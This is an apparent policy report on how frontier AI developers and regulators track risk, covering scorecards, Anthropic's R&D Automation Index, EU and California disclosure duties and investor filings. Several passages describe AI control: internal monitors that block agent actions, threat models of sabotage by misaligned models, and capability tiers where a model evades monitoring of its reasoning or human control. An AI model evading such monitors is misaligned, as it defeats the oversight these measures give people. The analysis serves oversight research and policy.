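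OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how short the public notice can be. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests "over the past few days". On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Staff may have watched the scores climb for months, and OpenAI was cautious in treating an uncertain result as a possible breach. But the framework has no published level between High and Critical at which preparations should begin.

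The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, had helped people think about how dangerous a model was on a scale that ran up to Critical. METR's review contains an example in which a reader could see the risk approaching. OpenAI had rated o1-preview as a medium biological risk, and later described its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

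Anthropic has also removed early warnings. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running, into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster work on safeguards, as an amber level on a conventional risk indicator does. The current policy has no such checkpoint. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer in effective compute in October 2024. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, the buffer would have given about ten months' notice, provided that effective compute could be measured reliably. Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

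Google DeepMind has the most explicit indicator. The early 2025 version of its framework provided for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Microsoft's four levels, from low to critical, could also show progress if the company applied them to each model.

| Developer | Levels below the most serious trigger | Stated timing | Grade for risk indicators |
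| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds, without published values | Yes | Partial elements only (close to a working equivalent) |
| Microsoft | Low, medium and high | Yes | Partial elements only |
| OpenAI | High | Before each covered deployment | Partial elements only |
| Anthropic | Known weapons before novel ones; none for automated research | Reports every three to six months | Partial elements only |
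| Meta | Moderate and high | Yes | Partial elements only |
| xAI | Unpublished tiers | Yearly, and before wider deployment | Partial elements only |
| Amazon, G42, Magic | Not established | Yes | Partial elements only |
| Naver | No capability thresholds | Yes | Partial elements only |
| Cohere, NVIDIA | No capability thresholds | No | Partial elements only (risk ratings that could serve as a measure) |

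The EU code could improve on this, because it requires measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the developer's models have not reached. A template on METR's website, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), adds an estimate of when the developer's models may reach the higher tiers. A company that published such an estimate and revised it with each round of tests would have to track how fast its models were approaching those tiers.

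## Scorecards, system cards and transparency reports: are indicators tracked over time?

Frontier AI developers publish many measurements, but outsiders can track few of them from one model to the next, and they rarely come with a threshold at which the developer must act. Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models are improving is the only current series known to have such a threshold.

### OpenAI's preparedness scorecard

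In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned a Scorecard to record each risk category's rating before and after safeguards. The company would not deploy a model rated above medium after safeguards, so the Scorecard had most of the parts of a key risk indicator (KRI).

OpenAI published the ratings in system cards, one model at a time. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A month later, it rated o1-preview medium. Anyone who read both cards could see that this risk had risen but was still within the company's limit.

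In an update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was revising the framework, including the risk thresholds. The new version, published in April, ended the series. OpenAI renamed the Scorecard "Capabilities Reports" and added Safeguards Reports. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, so a harmless model and one just short of High now get the same result.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk. The biological rating had nominally gone from low to medium to High in less than a year. The High rating is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the 2024 ratings also covered nuclear and radiological risk, OpenAI revised its thresholds in between, and it applied the High rating as a precaution. The risk very probably rose, but the ratings alone can't show by how much.

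No single public scorecard is known to have replaced the old one in 2026. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, and other information appears in separate documents. It announced Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity in a standalone post. Its November account of risk management is arranged by stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. Someone who wants to know whether biological risk has risen since the spring still has to compare the system cards.

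### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in words. The rating was "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The change to a less reassuring rating suggests that Anthropic doesn't choose its ratings only for appearances.

The risk assessment rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not define either term. They describe a threat in which AI systems that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own and deceive, could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic promises to report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

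A change in any of these could affect the rating. The newer model might be more capable, or might have behaved worse in tests. Anthropic's agents might have gained access to more of its systems, or staff might have become less sure of their evidence. Readers can't tell the cause from the change of wording, although each cause would call for a different response. If access were the problem, for example, the company could restrict it without retraining the model.

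The size of the change is also unclear. Suppose, as an invented example, that "very low" meant a yearly chance of less than 0.1% and "low" meant between 0.1% and 1%. An increase from 0.09% to 0.11% would change the rating, but an increase from 0.11% to 0.9% would not, even though it would make the risk about eight times as high. Anthropic may not use numerical boundaries at all.

Anthropic previously tracked sabotage risk model by model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on this risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The commitment usefully guaranteed repeated assessments, but it did not set a level of risk at which the company would act. Anthropic also has no published rule for what must happen when the rating moves from "very low" to "low". The ratings therefore get the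 grade "partial elements only".

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic's Risk Reports should make such changes easier to follow, because each assessment refers to a stated coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. In each report, Anthropic must also discuss whether any decisions since the previous report to use relevant models internally still seem reasonable in light of new information. Over several reports, this could show whether the company's judgements tend to be too optimistic.

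When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it wrote that they would "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. The policy itself requires conclusions about the level of risk but no number or fixed scale. Anthropic could publish a carefully reasoned report every three months and still leave readers unable to tell whether the risk had risen since the last one.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap measures progress on safeguards instead. Anthropic shares it with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, publishes a redacted version, and keeps old versions online. One goal it had met by April was an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic says falling short of a goal would "reflect poorly" on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a thezvi commentary on the first roadmap and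 report, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

A roadmap goal is a milestone that the company either reaches or misses, so it gives little information about partial progress. Some goals could become indicators. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for problems. If it published the share of those activities it currently logs, with a minimum and a date, outsiders would have a key control indicator (KCI).

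Only some Risk Reports require outside review. Anthropic must arrange one if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves the choice. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, evidence and redactions.

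METR did a narrower review of the August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed what it called their early warning threshold. An outside reviewer with access to private evidence therefore accepted the company's rating of the risk but doubted its reading of the indicator, a kind of disagreement that a company's own report would not reveal.

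The review appeared on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the report. That is slow for an indicator reading that might require action, but the 30-day target may not have applied because METR reviewed one section as part of a larger study.

Redactions limit how far others can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish those conclusions at the highest level and to disclose that redactions had affected them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and former Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing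 the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster.

That is a serious reason, particularly when the risk is the speed of AI development. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing the evidence, though this is considerably better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while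 a person supervises.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August it was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of it, but it had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The table sets the index out as a KRI.

| Part of a KRI | What Anthropic has made public | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Share of AI R&D work that Claude leads | Published |
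| Value | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Published |
| Trigger | No level known at which Anthropic must act | Unpublished, if it exists |
| Frequency | A plan to publish regularly, with no known interval | Partly published |
| Owner | No named person known | Unpublished, if one exists |
| Escalation | No known action or report that follows from a given value | Unpublished, if it exists |

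Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research, but the threshold is based on different measures, so an index of 26%, or even 60%, would not show whether the company had reached it. The index is graded "partial elements only".

A trigger would also have to leave enough time to respond. Suppose Anthropic set it at 50%. If the index kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would go from 26% to 50% in just under six months. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose from about 1:99 in February to 26:74 in August, a 35-fold increase, or roughly 1.8-fold per month. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the index would reach 50% in less than two months. It is safer to plan for the shorter time, so a company that needed four months to strengthen its safeguards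 should set its trigger well below 50%.

### Can Claude rate its own work?

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the fullest description of how Claude models made the ratings. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

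Using a separate model protects against some mistakes, but two Claude models may well apply the same standard for what counts as leading a task. They could overrate contributions that look impressive in written records and miss the conversation in which a researcher worked out what to do. Human reviewers could test this by rating a random sample without seeing Claude's answers.

Leniency alone probably doesn't explain the rise. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, it can't have wrongly rated more than 1% of February's work as leading, since less than 1% got that rating at all. It would have to have become far more lenient to reach 26% in August by mistake. This argument is weaker if much of the work had moved close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, where mistakes are easier to make. It fails if Anthropic used a newer Claude model for the later ratings and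 didn't re-rate February's work with it.

The task list could also distort the comparison. A list based on the work people did in July would miss tasks that they did in February but had since stopped doing, in some cases perhaps because Claude had automated them.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and it describes those releases as patchy. Even a flawed index is therefore an improvement if its method is published. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, and they could check the ratings.

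### An indicator with a trigger value

Anthropic's estimate of its rate of progress is closer to a complete key risk indicator (KRI). Its trigger value is a doubling of that rate, the policy's threshold for automated research. Successive publications have given figures for the rate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. METR's figure in November was 1.9 times.

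The policy also lists what Anthropic will do at the threshold: complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse the central logs of AI development, assess the alignment of its models systematically, and publish the results with outside review. Anthropic earns the grade "working equivalent described" for this one risk because it has a repeated measure, a trigger value and actions. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to keep publishing the estimate, and no single person is named as owner of the risk.

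METR's figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times. The trigger value of 2 lies well inside that range, so the data can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. A company could wait for better data or act as soon as the range includes the trigger. Under conventional risk management, it would decide which to do beforehand.

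The estimate also lags because it averages over the whole period since October 2025. If progress continued at the old pace for six months and then ran at 2.8 times that pace for another six, the average would be (1 + 2.8) / 2 = 1.9, even though the current pace would be far above the trigger. Shorter periods would give earlier warning but noisier figures because they would contain fewer models.

Within days of METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an investor filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

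As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. A forecast can cross a trigger before any existing model does, and a company that acts on forecasts gets more warning. But it is now less clear which duties apply. For example, the duty to arrange an outside review depends on a report covering a model that crosses the threshold. If only future models cross it, Anthropic could argue that this duty hasn't started yet. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, and that would be a natural place to settle the question.

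### Three measures of the same change

The R&D Automation Index, employees' estimates of their own productivity and the rate of progress give very different impressions of the same development.

| Measure | Reported value | Main weakness as an indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that Claude leads | 26% | Claude made the ratings |
| Employees' estimates of their productivity with the most capable internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Informal polls and interviews |
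| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | Wide range, slow to react |

Employees had reported about half that productivity gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports have drawn criticism before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain with a low-confidence guess that people would have to work about 1.55 times as fast without AI to get the same benefit. The author thought well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

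A twelvefold gain on individual tasks and a 1.9-fold gain in overall progress can both be true. People may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, and a project may still have to wait for computing power or for a long training run to finish. Anthropic warns in its own policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. A company should therefore tie each trigger to one defined measure, because if it could choose among these three after seeing the results, it could report almost any level of concern.

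*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. One is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff. Because this figure would come from company accounts, it would have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of Claude's contribution.

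### Figures on monitoring and misuse

Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the index was one of three kinds of measurement Anthropic released in September. The other two concern the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power between AI development and safety.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect. It blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

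A higher block rate could mean that agents were attempting more dangerous actions or that Anthropic had made the monitor stricter. The number of cases that reach human reviewers is even harder to interpret. If reviewers have time for only 50 cases a week, the figure will stay at 50 however many serious ones there are. Anthropic could get a clearer measure by planting a known number of dangerous actions and publishing the share that the monitors catch. That share would be a KCI if it had a required minimum.

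At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic cautions that much safety research takes time rather than computing power. Constantin reported in August that new monitoring at OpenAI brought a computing overhead of about 20%. Both companies' figures describe effort, which a developer could increase every month while the risk grew faster.

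Older kinds of transparency report deal mostly with misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published threat reports, consisting largely of case studies of fraud, hacking or influence operations. These help other defenders recognise the same methods, but they don't show how misuse changes over time, because each company selects its cases. A drop from ten cases in one report to six in the next might mean that misuse had fallen, or that investigators had spent months on one difficult case.

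| Publication or figure | Comparable over time? | Published trigger value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | No, the companies select the cases | None known |
| Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts | Partly, but it depends on user numbers and detection | None known |
| OpenAI's hub of safety test results | Partly, for models that took the same version of a test | None known |
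| Meta's reports on content and fake accounts | Largely, but for its social networks rather than its AI models | None known |
| Microsoft's yearly report on responsible AI | Mostly a description of processes | None known |
| Anthropic's figures on agent monitoring | Not yet, they cover a single month | None known |

The count of banned accounts is the most conventional series on misuse of AI models because it has a fixed period and a simple unit, but it would still need context. If bans rose from 1 million to 1.5 million while the number of accounts doubled, the ban rate would fall by a quarter, which might reflect better-behaved users or worse detection. Few people would want a fixed trigger on bans alone, because staff could stay below it by banning fewer accounts. A trigger on serious misuse that the company failed to notice for more than, say, a week would be harder to avoid in that way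 and would measure something closer to harm.

OpenAI's hub, which opened in 2025, shows several models' results side by side on tests such as resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). This is more convenient than searching through system cards, but the tests mostly measure how models respond to prohibited requests, not the dangerous capabilities behind the company's High and Critical levels.

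### Why successive models are hard to compare

A higher test score can come from a better model or from a different way of testing it. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations lacked techniques that can raise scores very substantially, such as allowing several attempts and keeping the best one. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer that adopted this method between two releases would report a much higher score even if the model had not changed.

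Safeguards can hide growth in a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose a newer model knows much more about dangerous pathogens, but its filters block most questions about them. A test of the finished product might give it a lower score than its predecessor, but anyone who stole the model and removed the filters would have a far more dangerous tool. Developers therefore need to track results over time separately for the model without safeguards and for the product customers use.

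According to thezvi, the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 between the two publications partly because the later one included recent internal models. Including them is better, because unreleased models do much of the research, but Anthropic would have to recalculate the earlier figures on the same basis before readers could treat the figures as a trend.

Developers can't keep every test indefinitely, because once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and its questions may have leaked into training data. To keep results comparable when they change tests, developers usually run an older model on the new test as well. Suppose last year's model scored 40% on the old test and 25% on a harder replacement, and this year's model scores 35% on the replacement. Performance on the new test has risen by 10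 percentage points, but without the older model's score on it, the results would look like a decline from 40% to 35%. The developer also needs to convert the trigger value to the new test before running the next model on it.

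## What law, investors and the White House accord make companies disclose

Developers chose to publish most of the documents discussed so far. The European Union and California now require some of the same information, and American securities rules have long made listed companies describe their main risks to investors. The required documents fill a few gaps in the voluntary ones, but the material most like a risk register goes to officials in confidence.

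| Source of the duty | What the company produces | Nearest part of the three tools | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | A framework with risk tiers, acceptance criteria and assigned responsibilities | Appetite limit, indicator triggers, risk owners | The EU AI Office in full, the public in summary |
| EU code of practice | A report on each model before release | Ratings and controls in a risk register | The EU AI Office in full, the public in summary |
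| California's SB 53 | A framework for catastrophic risks | Risk categories, thresholds, controls | The public, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report before each new model | Ratings for one model | The public, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Regularly updated ratings | A state agency, in confidence |
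| American securities rules | Risk factors and an account of the board's role | Risk descriptions | The public |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this obligation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

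Companies that accept the safety chapter must manage four risks by default. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists them as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It releases the model only if all the risks are acceptable.

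The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases this as a duty to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. The tiers need not amount to a risk appetite statement, because they describe abilities and companies can choose whether to add estimates of risk. A company could comply by promising never to release a tier 3 model without certain safeguards, even if it never decided how large a chance of catastrophe it would tolerate.

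The company also chooses its own level of acceptable risk. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, considers the important protection to be that a company must define its criteria in advance, so it cannot loosen them just before a release. This protection depends on how strictly the rules limit changes to the framework between releases.

The code's most demanding requirements concern who is responsible for systemic risk. It separates four jobs: overseeing how the company handles the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and giving independent assurance that this work is adequate. A company can comply by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to executives such as the head of research, monitoring to a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products, and assurance to the head of internal audit. This structure would be familiar to a bank's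 risk managers and is considerably fuller than what the voluntary frameworks describe.

Little of this is public. In its published summary, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of its Irish company and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on governance. The summary does not assign the other three roles, though the full version held by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may well do so.

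Before placing a model on the market, a company must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, this report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks. The company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU officials can therefore probably find out who owns biological risk at OpenAI, but outsiders can't. Even the officials may not find a risk register, since the code calls for a report on each model rather than one record of every current risk.

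### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires these developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage follow the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

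California law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, safety incidents and internal governance, among other things. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a risk register, a named owner for each risk or board approval.

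One reason may be that the law mostly follows what developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most ambitious ones failed. Few developers had published anything like a risk register, so legislators had few examples to copy.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months by default, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the agency in writing. The default is more frequent than most public reporting, and the summaries cover models that customers may never see.

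The public will not see the summaries, because lawmakers made them confidential and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures, according to an analysis of late amendments prepared for the California Legislature. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models they deploy internally. They intend their list for public system cards as well as confidential reports, so a developer could publish some of this information without a change in the law.

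The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says developers may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. They must keep the redacted material for five years, so an investigator could later check what a company had known.

Developers' descriptions of their own practice carry more weight as evidence because the law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, although it protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The same late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more than the fine.

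Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. The criticism is slightly harsh, because a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But the law doesn't provide for routine audits, so a breach would usually become known only through an employee or an incident.

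### What the compliance frameworks added

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major developer. The framework has tiers for assessing what models can do and covers safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

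The two documents cover different risks, according to the company's account of July 2026 on its transparency site (Anthropic).

| Risk | Threshold in the voluntary policy | Covered by the compliance framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | No | Yes |
| Offensive cyber operations | No | Yes |
| Misaligned models, including sabotage | Yes | Yes |
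| Automated AI research | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes |

Anthropic therefore still assesses the cyber and nuclear risks that the threshold table in its voluntary policy leaves out. It seems to have added harmful manipulation later, since its announcement of the framework did not list that risk.

The division also affects what California can enforce, because a developer with two frameworks can put its most demanding promises in the voluntary one. In the same announcement, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because companies could no longer quietly abandon their transparency practices. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, which was in its voluntary policy, not in the document it uses to comply with the law.

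OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly restores the lower risk levels that the company removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. For biological and chemical threats, tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels. Tier 1 covers both models that offer minimal advantage over public information and models that give experts minor help. A model could move from the first group to the second without leaving tier 1, so the scale still gives less warning than the old "low" and "medium" levels.

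OpenAI's new framework is more specific about loss of control. At tier 2, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement. It publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four default risks for which the EU code expects them.

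OpenAI also describes automated tests that serve as proxies for risk, with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. These tests nearly fit the definition of a key risk indicator (KRI). OpenAI does not publish the scores, and it runs the tests before deployment rather than at fixed intervals. It may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. On this description, the tests are about as close to a working KRI as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are.

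The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It found that these frameworks sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News (2026) in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Charnock and colleagues expect the act to require confidential periodic reports, as SB 53 and the EU code do.

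Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, the main element missing from California's law. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on "recent and pending" state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology lists SB 315 among those laws, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An audit requirement would change the evidence more than another published framework would, because an auditor could ask to see internal records.

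### What listed companies tell investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA file annual reports and proxy statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The annual report must describe the material risks of investing in the company, known as risk factors. The proxy statement, which shareholders receive before their annual meeting, must explain the board's role in overseeing risk. Neither document has to include a risk register or a risk appetite statement. All five companies list their shares on Nasdaq, which requires an audit committee but, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require an internal audit function.

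The SEC requires annual reports to state whether and how a company has made its cybersecurity processes part of its overall risk management system, but it has no equivalent rule for AI. The theft of model weights is a cybersecurity risk, so investors should be able to tell whether Alphabet or Microsoft handles it within a company-wide system. Neither company has to disclose this for AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control. A general statement about enterprise risk management (ERM) in a filing makes it likely that a risk register exists, but is only weak evidence that the register includes severe AI risks.

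A risk factor has a different purpose from an entry in a risk register, though the two may look alike. An invented example of a risk factor that resembles a register entry is "Misuse of our AI models could damage our reputation and expose us to lawsuits."

| | Risk factor in a filing | Entry in a risk register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main readers | Investors | Managers and the board |
| Harm that counts | Losses to the company | Any harm the company has decided to manage |
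| Rating | Usually none | Likelihood and severity, before and after safeguards |
| Owner and actions | Usually none | A named person, with dated actions |
| Updates | Yearly, with material changes each quarter | Whenever the risk changes |

The gap between society's losses and the developer's is especially large for AI. Suppose an incident that would do $50 billion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the developer would have to pay $2 billion of that. The expected loss is $500 million a year for society and $20 million for the company. A developer with $100 billion in revenue could reasonably consider $20 million too small to mention to investors.

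Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks without ranking them, because a clear warning helps their defense if shareholders later sue. The SEC's staff often ask companies to remove descriptions of safeguards from risk factors, since these can make a warning sound weaker. A company may therefore record an owner, rating and controls for a risk internally even if its published risk factor includes none of them. A risk factor alone earns the grade "partial elements only" for a risk register.

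When a company first offers shares to the public, its prospectus must contain risk factors, but the company does not have to describe the board's role in risk oversight until it files a proxy statement. Many companies describe it earlier by choice.

Investor documents can still contain information that safety documents do not. Anthropic stated in a November 2026 investor filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, though this concerns a risk indicator, not who oversees the risk. What xAI's parent company and OpenAI have told investors about risk oversight is unconfirmed.

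### Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

The broadest evidence on corporate disclosure comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them for 24 AI risks. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people reviewed the result for each company and risk. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

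Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

The study covers only some frontier developers. It includes 15 developers of general-purpose AI, but developing it is the main role of only four. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are large enough to be in the sample, so it covers at least five of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The study selected only publicly listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

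The 13 general-purpose developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, compared with 2.9 for all 100. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Of the 100 companies, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. In a companion survey, 272 experts had rated both risks among the most severe.

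Saeri and colleagues excluded system cards and other documents about individual models, where developers often discuss misalignment. The figure of two in 13 may therefore understate what these companies have published. The exclusion makes the study more useful for judging whether severe AI risks appear in documents that describe a company as a whole. In early 2026, most of the large developers in the sample did not mention misalignment in those documents.

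Financial interest explains part of the pattern. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. They also cite Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who found that American annual reports discuss AI mainly as a legal and competitive concern. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged "weapons and cyberattacks", but some of them may have been worried about AI-assisted hackers rather than about what their own models make possible.

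Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed, so the researchers could not match measures to risks as they had planned. A risk register links measures to risks in every row, so the companies either have no such register for AI or publish only parts of it.

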